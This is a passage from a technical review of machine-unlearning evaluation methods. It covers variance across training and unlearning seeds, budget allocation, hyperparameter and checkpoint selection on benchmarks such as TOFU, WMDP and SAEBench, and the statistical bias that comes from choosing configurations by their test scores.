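Lanyon and colleagues measured how much of the variation comes from the training seed and how much from the unlearning seed. *Deep Unlearn* (2024) had already applied unlearning methods to original models from ten training seeds. Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each, for a total of 750 unlearned models per method and forget set. The models were ResNet-18 image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-20. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small pictures, and CIFAR-20 groups the same pictures into 20 broader classes. Each method had to make the classifier forget either a whole class or one subclass of a broader class. Forget accuracy is accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, and retain accuracy is accuracy on test images of the others.

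Let $Z$ be the score of an unlearned model and $S$ the training seed of the model it came from. The variance of $Z$ splits into two parts:

$$\operatorname{var}(Z) = \underbrace{\operatorname{var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Z \mid S]\big)}_{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{var}(Z \mid S)\big]}_{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}$$

To get the training part, one averages the scores of all unlearning runs from each trained model and takes the variance of those averages. The unlearning part is the variance among runs from the same trained model, averaged over the trained models. The training part as a share of the total is the intraclass correlation coefficient:

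$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}$$

It equals the correlation between the scores of two unlearned models that started from the same trained model. A value of 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from the starting model, as with the corrected SSD, and a value of 0 means that none of it does.

Suppose a team trains $I$ models, runs unlearning $J$ times from each, and reports the average score $\bar Z$. Its variance is

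$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

With a single trained model ($I = 1$), adding unlearning runs shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below $\sigma^2_{\text{train}}$. Yet the image-classification papers that Lanyon and colleagues cite usually use one trained model with three to ten unlearning seeds.

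How much the training seed matters depends on the method. UNSIR learns noise images that stand in for the forgotten class and briefly trains the classifier on them. In whole-class forgetting, its forget accuracy had an average training variance of 38.6 and an unlearning variance of 22.9 (standard deviations of 6.2 and 4.8 points). The mean of ten unlearning runs would have a standard error of 6.4 points if all ten started from the same trained model, but 2.5 points if each started from a separately trained one.

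The unlearning seed sometimes matters more than the training seed. For Random Labels, which trains the classifier on wrong labels for the forgotten images, the part of the variation due to the unlearning seed was 43.4 when the task was to forget a subclass, and the part due to the training seed was 7.2. For Bad Teacher, which trains the classifier to imitate an untrained one on those images, the parts were 12.0 and 7.6. Lanyon and colleagues acknowledge these cases, but their argument depends only on the training part not being close to zero, because extra unlearning runs never average it away.

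### Dividing a compute budget

Since training costs more than unlearning, it can pay to run unlearning more than once from each trained model. If training takes $c_{\text{train}}$ seconds and one unlearning run with its evaluation takes $c_{\text{unlearn}}$, a budget $C$ pays for $I = C/(c_{\text{train}} + J c_{\text{unlearn}})$ trained models. Putting this into the variance of the mean gives

$$\operatorname{var}(\bar Z) = \frac{1}{C}\,\big(c_{\text{train}} + J c_{\text{unlearn}}\big)\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

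A larger $J$ raises the first bracket and lowers the second. The product is smallest at

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mathrm{ICC}}{\mathrm{ICC}} \cdot \frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{unlearn}}}}$$

which Lanyon and colleagues round up to a whole number. The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so extra money should go into more trained models and not into more runs per model.

For UNSIR's forget accuracy, the average ICC was 0.516. (Dividing the average variances gives 0.63, because an average of ratios differs from a ratio of averages.) Training took 995 seconds. Unlearning took 25 and the evaluation 180, so one unlearning run cost 205 seconds in all. The formula gives

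$$J = \sqrt{\frac{0.484}{0.516} \cdot \frac{995}{205}} = 2.1$$

or 3 after rounding up. If training cost a hundred times as much as unlearning, the same ICC would call for 10 runs per model.

The exact choice hardly matters as long as there are many trained models. The table shows what could be achieved in one day on one GPU, using UNSIR's average variances.

| Trained models | Unlearning runs from each | Standard error of mean forget accuracy (points) |
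|---|---|---|
| 1 | 416 | 6.2 |
| 28 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 53 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 61 | 2 | 0.91 |
| 72 | 1 | 0.92 |

One, two or three runs per model work about equally well, but spending the whole day on a single trained model makes the standard error almost seven times as large.

### How many seeds a narrow interval takes

The same variances show how many trained models a team needs for a 95% interval of a chosen width $W$:

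$$I = \left(\frac{2 \times 1.96}{W}\right)^2\left(\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{unlearn}}}{J}\right)$$

Lanyon and colleagues calculated this for each forget class. The table gives their means and standard deviations for an interval of ±1 point.

| Training seeds needed | Forget accuracy, whole class | Forget accuracy, subclass | Retain accuracy, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, original code | 2 ± 2 | 27 ± 59 | 494 ± 752 |
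| SSD, corrected | 1,749 ± 2,032 | 1,134 ± 764 | 358 ± 643 |
| LFSSD, original code | 1 ± 0 | 1 ± 0 | 43 ± 103 |
| LFSSD, corrected | 1 ± 0 | 168 ± 142 | 1 ± 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 12 ± 14 | 43 ± 23 | 1 ± 0 |
| UNSIR | 184 ± 213 | 160 ± 128 | 1 ± 0 |
| Random Labels | 1 ± 0 | 56 ± 69 | 1 ± 0 |

LFSSD is a variant of SSD that doesn't need the training loss. The number of seeds ranges from 1 to well over 1,000, so no single number suits every method. The standard deviations are often larger than the means, which implies that a few difficult classes account for much of the total. For a single forget class, UNSIR with 184 trained models and three unlearning runs each would take about three and a half days on one processor.

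An entry of 1 means that the score barely varied. For Random Labels on a whole class, this is probably because forget accuracy fell to zero nearly every time. A team can't know the variances in advance or estimate them from a single seed, so it needs a pilot with several trained models before it can use the formula.

The figures for the corrected SSD need some caution because Lanyon and colleagues fixed the code but kept the old hyperparameters, leaving proper tuning to later work. The corrected version's forget accuracy on whole classes had a standard deviation of about 21 points between trained models, while the original code's hardly varied. Some of that variation may come from a threshold that no longer suits the method.

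A target of ±1 point is also strict. The number of trained models needed is inversely proportional to the square of the interval's width, so an interval of ±5 points for UNSIR would require about eight trained models instead of 184. That precision is enough to distinguish a method that leaves 5% accuracy on the forgotten class from one that leaves 25%.

### A small test on a language model

Lanyon and colleagues also ran a small experiment on TOFU's 1% task with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained five copies of the model on the fictional authors, each with a different seed, then ran each unlearning method once on each copy. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the scores from the five seeds spanned nearly the whole possible range on both forget quality and TOFU's utility score, which measures retention.

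Some of the spread in forget quality probably comes from the test's 40 questions, because small changes shift the p-value a lot. Forget quality is 0.91 if the gap between the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain model is 5 questions in 40, and 0.16 if the gap is 10. Even with perfect forgetting, five p-values from independent samples would span two-thirds of the scale on average, though the shared questions probably reduce this. Even so, five widely scattered forget-quality scores on this task are weak evidence that the amount of forgetting varied.

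The 40 questions can't explain the spread in utility, because TOFU computes utility on other questions. Utility is a harmonic mean of several scores, so one score near zero pulls it towards zero, and a model that fails one part of the test can look as if it had failed all of it. But a run that ends near zero has still done serious damage somewhere, which a team that ran only one seed could miss.

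The experiment ran unlearning once per trained model, so it shows only the combined variance from training and unlearning. Lanyon and colleagues attribute the spread to the starting models, but for any method that shuffles its data, the unlearning seed changed too. Two or three unlearning runs per model would have separated the two sources, and would have been practical, since training one model took about ten minutes. All five models shared the same pretraining, so the experiment covers only the variation from the short final round of training.

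### What the unlearning competition found

A NeurIPS competition in late 2023 produced the largest set of repeated unlearning runs. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) report in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* that nearly 1,200 teams took part. The teams tried to remove the influence of some people's photographs from a classifier that estimates age from faces.

The organisers defined success in terms of many runs. Retraining without the forget set under different seeds gives a collection of slightly different models, and unlearning under different seeds gives another. For each forgotten photograph, an attacker sees the output of one model and guesses which collection the model came from. Unlearning is better when the attacker guesses less accurately. Under this definition, a method has to get the spread between runs right, whereas Lanyon and colleagues treat that spread as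 noise around an average.

During the competition, the organisers saved computing time by starting all 512 unlearning runs from one original model, and compared the results with 512 retrained models. Afterwards they examined the leading methods with a procedure that needed much more computation. For each of 20 repetitions, they trained 1,024 new original models and 1,024 new retrained ones.

Reusing one original model underrated one of the leading methods, by the team Fanchuan, which adds no noise. Such a method produces 512 very similar models from the same original, which an attacker can easily tell from 512 varied retrained ones. The full procedure uses a new original each time, so the starting models supply the variety. Other procedures that used many original models gave scores similar to those of the full procedure, and the ranking of the methods was stable among them. Drawing repeatedly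 from a fixed pool of 8,192 models of each kind also came close to the full procedure, with less than half the compute.

Lanyon and colleagues criticise the work of Triantafillou and colleagues for using single training seeds and for concentrating on variation between unlearning seeds and among retrained models. In Lanyon and colleagues' own experiments, both kinds of variation were typically smaller than the variation between training seeds. The criticism applies to the live scoring but not to the main analysis, which used thousands of original models. Triantafillou and colleagues also found that evaluation on a single original model misjudges the method with the least randomness of its own, so the two groups agree on the central point.

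The two studies leave open how much testing on a single starting model distorts results. Triantafillou and colleagues describe only one distortion, Fanchuan's low score, while Lanyon and colleagues found large swings for several methods. The kind of method may matter, because several competition entries reset or disturb much of the model before repairing it (one resets 99% of the weights in its main layers), which probably erases many of the differences between starting models. SSD changes only selected weights and leaves the rest as they were. For language models, methods that lightly edit a finished model may therefore need testing on more starting models than methods that change it heavily.

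### Seeds on WMDP

On WMDP, researchers can't redraw the training seed, because that would mean repeating the pretraining. In the variance formula, $I$ is stuck at 1.

Whether one model is enough depends on the claim. A company checking whether unlearning removed virology knowledge from its own model needs to test only the model it will release. A paper that recommends a method for models in general has a sample of one. The best available substitute is to test several base models. RMU lowered MMLU by 15 points on Qwen3-8B and by fewer than two on Zephyr-7B, a far larger difference than any seed has produced in the WMDP results here. Base models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training seeds, but it is a fairer test of whether a method works on other models. A weaker option that needs less compute is to repeat only the last stage of training.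 Zephyr-7B, for example, was made by further training the open model Mistral-7B, and that further training could be repeated with different seeds.

The unlearning seed can still vary. For RMU, this means shuffling the data and drawing a new target vector for each run. The vector must stay fixed during the run. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a related method on Zephyr-7B and found that a fixed random vector lowered WMDP accuracy from 54.4% to 26.5%. Drawing a new vector at every step did not cause forgetting, because the successive targets conflicted.

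RMU's random vector points in a broadly similar direction from one seed to the next, because none of its entries is negative. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes each entry as a random number between 0 and 1, drawn before the vector is scaled to length one. Two such vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, or an angle of 41 degrees, whereas two fully random directions in a space this large would be almost at right angles. Ten RMU seeds therefore cover only a small part of the possible directions.

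Recent papers report little variation between unlearning seeds on WMDP. Each row of the table covers three seeds, and the ± figures are treated as standard deviations. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) reports the 70-billion-parameter result, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the Zephyr-7B results.

| Result | WMDP test | Accuracy, % | 95% margin for the mean |
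|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Biology | 24.8 ± 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | Cybersecurity | 24.6 ± 0.5 | 1.2 |
| *Forget What Comes Next*, Llama-3-70B | Cybersecurity | 27.6 ± 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Seo and Kim, RMU on LLaDA-8B | Cybersecurity | 43.10 ± 0.15 | 0.4 |

The last column is wider than the published ± because three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. For a mean of three, the margin is 4.30 standard deviations divided by $\sqrt{3}$. The multiplier is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96 because the standard deviation is itself uncertain. The true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one. With ten seeds, that range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. For RMU on Zephyr-7B, ten runs with evaluation would take little more than an hour and a half.

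A small spread between seeds doesn't mean that a method works reliably, because runs that barely change the model will also give similar scores. RMU has the smallest spread in the table, but it hardly changed the original model's score of 43.02%.

Seo and Kim also isolated one source of randomness in one of their control methods, which suppresses randomly chosen directions in the model's activations. They kept the unlearning seed fixed and drew the directions three times, which gave a cybersecurity accuracy of 30.23 ± 0.75. A team could do the same for RMU by redrawing its random vector with the data order fixed, then changing the data order with the vector fixed.

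Seo and Kim's results also show that a ranking from one seed can be unreliable. In a single-seed comparison, a method that adapts to the stage of text generation scored 40.9% on cybersecurity, against 42.0% for a simpler version (lower is better). In a later comparison with three seeds, the simpler version was slightly better, at 41.2% against 41.4%. The data splits had also changed, so Seo and Kim don't attribute the reversal to the seeds alone.

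They published intervals for the single-seed comparison, but computed them by resampling questions, and they state that these intervals leave out variation between seeds. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) also states that it used one seed, and it reports no seed variance. Disclosing these limits is better than presenting an interval over questions as if it measured variation between runs.

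A few seeds are enough to detect a large difference. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares an existing method with and without an added component on TOFU, using three seeds. The component raised the overall unlearning score by 0.100 ± 0.003, which is a clear gain even with the wide margin of error for three runs. It also made the forgotten answers harder to restore by further training, by 0.101 ± 0.032 on a scale where 1 is full recovery. With three seeds, the interval for this second gain runs from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the component almost certainly helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

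### Reporting the best seed

Publishing only the best of ten seeds is selection, just as choosing the best of ten configurations is, even though all ten runs use the same configuration. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations below their mean. With the 0.9-point spread of the 70-billion-parameter result, reporting the lowest score would make forgetting look 1.4 points better. With UNSIR's variances on image classifiers, it would make forgetting look 12 points better.

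A good seed does not transfer to another model the way a good hyperparameter might, because the same seed produces an unrelated run once the model or the data changes. Anyone who adopts the method should expect the average result, so a paper about a method should report the average and the spread across seeds.

Choosing the best seed is reasonable when a company will release only one model. If one of ten unlearned models really has forgotten more than the others, the company should release that one. But part of its measured lead will be luck with the test questions, so the company needs fresh questions to measure how much the model has forgotten.

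Selection can also bias an average over seeds. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* chose a configuration, ran it again with two more seeds, and averaged all three runs. If the original run's score influenced the choice, that score is probably a little too good, and it makes up a third of the mean. Replacing it with a run on a new seed would remove the problem.

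## How hyperparameters and checkpoints are chosen

Configuration usually changes an unlearning score far more than the seed does. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their unlearning runs and found a standard deviation of about half a point in accuracy. When they varied the settings of RMU on Llama-3-8B, most combinations either left the model unaffected or seriously damaged its general ability. Teams therefore have to search over configurations, and they publish the model that scored best on some measure.

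Appendices often list the settings a team tried, but less often name the scores used to choose between them. Readers need the list to know how many candidates there were, and the scores to know whether the team computed its published result on questions it had already used to pick the model.

### The searches behind the WMDP table

Li and colleagues compared RMU with three older methods on Zephyr-7B and described a hyperparameter search for each. LLMU lowers the probability the model assigns to the forget set while training it on random answers and ordinary text. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on the retain set and differ from them on the forget set. SSD is the weight-shrinking method described earlier, adapted to language models.

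| Method | Settings searched | Configurations |
|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 4 learning rates, 3 numbers of steps, 3 forget weights | 36 |
| SCRUB | 6 loss weights, 3 learning rates | 18, plus some shorter runs at the highest learning rate |
| SSD | 6 thresholds, 6 dampening constants | 36 |
| RMU | Layer, 3 numbers of steps, retain weight $\alpha$, scale $c$ | Unknown |

The number of configurations tried for RMU is unknown because Li and colleagues report only the final values of $\alpha$ and $c$. They searched from the third layer through the last, which covers 30 of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers. Testing all three step counts at each of those layers would take 90 configurations, before any change to $\alpha$ or $c$. Searching one setting at a time would have taken far fewer.

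The other totals are minimums. For SSD, the team chose the ranges in the table after some manual exploration, and the 36 runs do not include those earlier ones.

Li and colleagues do not say which data they used to make the choice. They assume no access to WMDP questions because they want methods that remove a whole area of knowledge from limited samples. That assumption rules out training on the questions, but it still allows a team to pick the configuration with the best WMDP score. They also plot the WMDP and MMLU accuracy of many candidates from a hyperparameter search, and these test scores most likely guided the choice. However, the plot comes from the first release of the benchmark and of the method, so it may not show the search that produced the final RMU settings.

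The team could easily have set some questions aside, as they did in another experiment in the same paper. There, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's activations. They trained it on half of the biology and cybersecurity questions and tested it on the other half.

Some choices are made by comparing results but don't appear in any hyperparameter grid. Li and colleagues first collected retain sets of general biology papers and ordinary programming text, which are close to the forgotten topics. They then found that RMU performed better with Wikipedia text and used that instead. This was a sensible decision, but a count of configurations leaves it out.

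The missing rule also makes the older methods' results hard to interpret. LLMU lowered biology accuracy by only 4 points, from 63.7% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell by 13 points, to 44.7%. The original model seems preferable to that one. The 36 configurations may well have included gentler ones that kept more general knowledge, or harsher ones that removed more biology knowledge. Readers can't tell whether the published row shows LLMU's best compromise or simply its lowest WMDP score.

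### SAEBench's explicit rule

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) states its selection rule in full. It evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Unlearning is one of the benchmark's eight measures of SAE quality.

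The method does not change the language model's weights. It measures how often each feature is active on 1,024 passages from WMDP's biology forget set and on 1,024 from Wikipedia. It discards features that are active too often on Wikipedia, then selects those active most often on the biology passages. Whenever a selected feature becomes active while the model answers a question, the method sets it to a large negative value.

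This procedure has three hyperparameters: the limit on Wikipedia activity (two values), the number of features (10 or 20) and the size of the negative value (four values), which gives 16 configurations for each SAE. Karvonen and colleagues run all 16, keep those with MMLU accuracy above 0.99, and report the lowest WMDP biology accuracy among them.

The 99% threshold can be met, even though no language model of this size scores that high on standard MMLU, because the benchmark uses only questions that the original model answers correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The original model therefore scores 100% by construction, and the rule allows a loss of less than one point. The questions come from four subjects unrelated to biology: high school US history, high school geography, college computer science and human aging.

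The filter removes questions that the model answered correctly only by guessing, which makes a later wrong answer more informative but also shrinks the test. The main experiments use Gemma-2-2B, a small model that probably answers only a minority of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions correctly in all 24 orders. If 200 MMLU questions remained after filtering, a configuration would pass with one wrong answer but fail with two.

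The winning configuration is therefore chosen and scored on the same questions. Karvonen and colleagues describe the result as the best unlearning that an SAE achieves with acceptable side effects, which is accurate for those questions. On new questions, the winning configuration would probably produce slightly less unlearning and might miss the MMLU threshold.

Even so, this is better practice than leaving the rule unstated. The grid is public, every SAE gets the same 16 attempts, and a reader can work out how many candidates each number was chosen from. The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because the minimum covers only configurations that pass the MMLU filter. An SAE with 12 passing configurations has more chances of a lucky low score than one with three. Karvonen and colleagues also advise developers to train several SAEs at different sparsity levels before claiming an improvement,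 partly to avoid mistaking noise for progress.

Later work has adopted the rule. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, use it to compare a new kind of SAE with two existing kinds on eight combinations of model and layer. The new kind produces the most forgetting in six of them, beating the runner-up by 2 or 3 points each time. Leads this small are weak evidence, because every score is the best of a sweep on the test questions and the table gives no measure of spread.

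Karvonen and colleagues point out that the unlearning test needs a model that does better than chance on MMLU. Two of the four models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small, are probably too small to do so. A model that guesses will almost never answer the same question correctly in all 24 orders of the answer choices, so if Zhu and colleagues applied the filter, their scores for these two models rest on very few questions.

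### Why training loss can't decide

The loss, the number that training minimises, is a much poorer guide to how training is going in unlearning than in most machine learning. Elsewhere, a falling loss usually means the model is improving, at least until it starts to memorise its training data.

*UnlearningSoup* demonstrates this on TOFU's 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B. It compares the training loss with a score that combines forgetting and retention:

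$$\mathrm{DS} = 100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

Here $F$ measures the model's memorisation of the forget set and $R$ its memorisation of the retain set. Both run from 0 to 1, so a perfect model has $F = 0$, $R = 1$ and a deviation score (DS) of 0. The main version of the score uses extraction strength, which is high when the model needs only a little of a memorised answer to complete the rest. One tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B model had forgotten everything in the forget set ($F = 0$) but kept little of the retain set ($R = 0.35$), for a DS of 65. Another had $F = 0.09$ and $R = 0.85$, for a DS of 17.

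As the model moved away from its original weights, the training loss kept improving, while the deviation score first improved and then got worse. Selecting the checkpoint with the lowest loss would therefore have missed the one with the best deviation score.

The form of the loss helps to explain this. One of the simplest methods, gradient difference, minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ell_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

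where each $\ell$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. The minus sign rewards the model for making the forgotten answers unlikely, and the reward has no limit. Suppose that the probability of a forgotten answer has already fallen to one in a thousand. Pushing it down to one in a million lowers the total loss by another $\ln 1000 = 6.9$, although the model was already very unlikely to give that answer. With $\lambda = 1$, the retain loss could rise by almost 6.9 and the total would still fall, so training can go on reporting progress while it ruins the model.

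Not every method has this flaw. RMU's loss can't fall below zero, and several newer methods reduce the pressure on answers that the model has already forgotten. *UnlearningSoup* tested two of these newer methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and weighted gradient ascent (WGA), and found that the deviation score could still change rapidly when the loss changed only slightly. The maps of loss and score cover small Llama and Qwen models on TOFU, so they don't show how large the mismatch is for RMU on WMDP. But RMU's loss measures the distance between activations and a random vector, and a given distance doesn't guarantee a given accuracy.

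The appendix to *UnlearningSoup* offers a simple geometric picture. Near a good solution, the squared deviation score behaves roughly like a bowl in the space of model weights. A straight path from the original model goes down one side of the bowl and, if the run lasts too long, up the other. An overshot model can then improve by moving part of the way back:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + t\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}$$

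With $t = 1$ this is the unlearned model, and smaller values of $t$ mix in more of the original weights. Only the score identifies the best $t$, because the training loss is lowest at a different $t$.

Researchers therefore have a good reason to measure forgetting while they tune. Other questions about the same topic would also show when a run has gone too far, so they don't have to use the test questions. But the benchmark's questions are the ones at hand, and the scoring program already runs on them.

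### Settings that don't carry over

Good hyperparameter settings often don't transfer between models. If they did, a team could tune on one model and report results on another, and the tuning would do little to inflate the reported results.

The RMU settings that Li and colleagues chose for Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B had little in common. For the larger Mixtral-8x7B, they used layer 7, as for Zephyr-7B, but a scale $c$ of 300 instead of Zephyr-7B's 6.5. Kolbeinsson and colleagues searched five values of $\alpha$ and five run lengths for Llama-3-8B, and chose layer 3, $\alpha = 1000$ and 250 training steps. They list the layers searched as "[3, 17]", which gives 50 configurations if it means two layers and 375 if it means every layer from 3 to 17. They describe the procedure as a grid search but don't say which questions they used to choose the settings.

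They also tried RMU on Yi-1.5-9B but couldn't find settings that worked, so they left those cells of their results table empty. This is useful to know because Li and colleagues had success with Yi-34B, and someone who read only their paper might expect RMU to work on a smaller model from the same family.

*UnlearningSoup* reports similar trouble on TOFU. In its example, finding the best configuration took up to seven runs, and moving to another model or dataset took about six more. With identical settings, Qwen models lost more than Llama models, so a configuration that stopped at the right point on Llama went too far on Qwen.

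The number of runs therefore grows quickly. For TOFU's 10% task, *UnlearningSoup* tunes seven methods on six models with seven runs each, which is 294 runs for one set of tables. Few teams can inspect this many models closely, so they have to use an automatic score to make most of the choices.

### Choosing on TOFU and MUSE

*UnlearningSoup* explains these choices more openly than most papers. On TOFU, it picks the run with the best deviation score, which is based on extraction strength on the forget and retain data. Extraction strength is also part of the overall quality score in its results tables, so the paper selects runs using part of the score it reports. It uses extraction strength because it is quick to compute. For gradient difference on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, computing extraction strength takes about three seconds, compared with under three minutes for a full evaluation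 and about ten minutes for a training run.

The search covers the forget weight, the learning rate, any method-specific settings, and the random seed. The paper includes the seed because it can affect final performance, so some tuned results may have been selected because of a lucky seed.

On WMDP, each method gets six runs. There is no quick substitute score, so every run gets the full evaluation, on the same measures as the results table. MUSE also requires choosing a checkpoint, because each run lasts ten epochs (passes through the training data) and saves a checkpoint after each one. The final results come from these ten checkpoints, but the appendix doesn't give the rule for choosing among them. It lists only six full evaluations for the six runs, so it's unclear how the 60 checkpoints were compared.

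MUSE stopped its runs by comparing the unlearned model with a retain model. This fixed target leaves less room to pick a flattering checkpoint than searching for the best score does, but it still requires a retain model and scores taken during the run.

*UnlearningSoup* proposes a method that reduces the training needed for the search, but not the number of score checks. It mixes the weights of existing models, as in the formula above, and keeps a mixture only if the score doesn't get worse. On TOFU, one version needs two training runs instead of seven, but eight checks of the deviation score instead of seven. The other starts from all seven tuned models and uses 13 checks.

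By construction, the second version can't do worse than the best tuned model on the score that guides it, so some apparent gain is guaranteed even if mixing adds nothing. Luck probably doesn't explain the largest improvements, such as a 22% higher quality score for gradient difference on the smallest Llama model, but it could explain the smallest ones. For the strongest method on WMDP, mixing lowered the combined biology and cybersecurity accuracy from 26.6% to 26.2%, which is about half the standard error of a single score on those 3,260 questions.

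### Unequal tuning

A team that proposes a new method has seen it fail and knows which settings matter and roughly where the good values lie. For the methods it compares against, it often relies on published defaults and a short search. The new method can then outperform the others because it was tuned more carefully, even if nobody intended this.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues show how much careful tuning can matter. When Maini and colleagues introduced TOFU, gradient difference seemed only slightly better than plain gradient ascent. Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that it could do much better on WMDP with far more weight on the retain loss, which the forget loss otherwise outweighed. With that change, it could compete with RMU. A comparison that left the weight near 1 would have made gradient difference look weak because of one badly chosen hyperparameter.

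The WMDP comparison may have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues did tune the older methods, trying 36 configurations each for two of them. But they adapted SCRUB and SSD from image classification, and note that SCRUB is known to do badly when most of the relevant training data is missing, as it was here. They developed RMU, including its retain set, on this benchmark. After the older methods did poorly on Zephyr-7B, the team didn't run them on the two larger models. RMU's lead on Zephyr-7B is probably too large for tuning alone to explain, though its exact size is uncertain.

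Giving every method the same number of runs makes comparisons fairer, but methods with more hyperparameters have more combinations to search. The table uses the grids that *UnlearningSoup* lists for TOFU, excluding the four seeds. SatImp weights each word by how well the model still retains it.

| Method | Possible configurations | Share that seven different configurations cover |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 9 | 78% |
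| NPO | 18 | 39% |
| WGA | 27 | 26% |
| SatImp | 81 | 9% |

Seven runs can cover nearly all of the grid for gradient difference but leave most of SatImp's grid untested, so giving methods the same number of runs doesn't ensure that they are tuned equally thoroughly. This doesn't necessarily put SatImp at a disadvantage, because its published defaults may already be good.

In OpenUnlearning, Dorna and colleagues gave each method about 27 trials. They defend tuning on the forget set itself, and they rank the methods by a combined score. The equal budget removes the most obvious source of unfairness, which is tuning one method at length while running others on default settings. Readers also know how many candidates each result was chosen from, so they can estimate how much selection inflated the winning score.

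Tuning time depends mainly on the model and the method. At the speeds *UnlearningSoup* reports for TOFU's 10% task, running and fully evaluating 27 configurations of gradient difference on a 1-billion-parameter model would take about six hours on one graphics processor. Doing the same for NPO on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 32 hours. That is manageable for one comparison, but the total becomes large for a paper that covers seven methods and six models.

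A fixed number of trials also doesn't help if the grid misses the right values. For gradient ascent, Kolbeinsson and colleagues list a search over four learning rates and seven amounts of training data, or 28 configurations, almost as many as in OpenUnlearning. Two of the learning rates are very low and two are very high. The rate they finally used, 0.00005, falls between the two pairs, at ten times the higher low rate and a twentieth of the lower high rate. It isn't on the list, so a team that kept to the published grid would run all 28 trials without testing it. Kolbeinsson and colleagues must have found it in some other way, perhaps in runs that the appendix leaves out.

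## How much selection on the test questions inflates forgetting

When a team tries 27 configurations and publishes the one with the lowest accuracy on the test questions, that accuracy is low partly because of good unlearning and partly by chance, so the same model would on average score higher on new questions. The size of this selection bias depends mainly on the number of questions, the number of configurations and how similar the models' answers are.

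### Why the lowest score is too low

Suppose two configurations both have a true accuracy of 30%, and the team reports the lower of their test scores. For simplicity, assume each score is off by 1.3 points, up or down with equal probability. In three of the four possible outcomes, at least one score is too low and the team reports 28.7%. It reports 31.3% only if both errors go up. The average reported score is therefore 29.35%, which is below the true accuracy of both configurations. On new questions, the selected configuration's error would again be equally likely to go up or down, so its average score would be 30%.

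With 27 candidates, the chance that every error goes up is one in 134 million. Real errors also vary in size and roughly follow a normal distribution, so the lowest score usually comes from an unusually large error. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of a single score and $m_k$ the average value of the largest of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If all $k$ configurations have the same true accuracy $p$ and their errors are independent, then

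$$\mathbb{E}[\text{lowest score}] = p - m_k\,\sigma$$

The value of $m_k$ never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, and for $k = 27$ it is 2.0. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, $\sigma$ is 1.3 points at a true accuracy of 30%, so the lowest of 27 scores averages 27.4%, which is 2.6 points too low. On 100 questions, the lowest score averages about 21%, which is 9 points too low and below chance.

Some unlearning papers use tests of about 100 questions. *RepSelect* (2026) measures forgetting on 95 biology questions filtered from WMDP. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) uses 112, but keeps them separate from the questions used for development.

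An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for selection on the test questions, because it assumes that nobody chose the model by its score. The equivalence test described earlier makes the same assumption, so it caps the chance of a false claim at 5% only for a single model. If 27 independent candidates all have a true accuracy exactly at the equivalence limit, the chance that at least one of them passes is $1 - 0.95^{27}$, or 75%.

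### Errors that the candidates share

Independent errors are the worst case. All configurations answer the same questions, and if the test happens to contain many hard ones, every candidate scores low. That shifts the whole field and doesn't help one candidate beat another. Let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of two candidates. The score of candidate $i$ is then

$$p + \sigma\left(\sqrt{r}\,Z_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,Z_i\right)$$

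where $Z_0$ is the luck that all candidates share and $Z_i$ is the candidate's own. The shared part averages zero and has no influence on which candidate wins, so only the second part contributes:

$$\text{selection bias} = m_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-r}$$

The table gives the bias in points for candidates with a true accuracy of 30%.

| Candidates | $m_k$ | 1,273 questions, $r=0$ | 1,273 questions, $r=0.6$ | 100 questions, $r=0$ | 100 questions, $r=0.6$ |
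|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.35 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| 270 | 2.84 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 13.0 | 8.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 14.9 | 9.4 |

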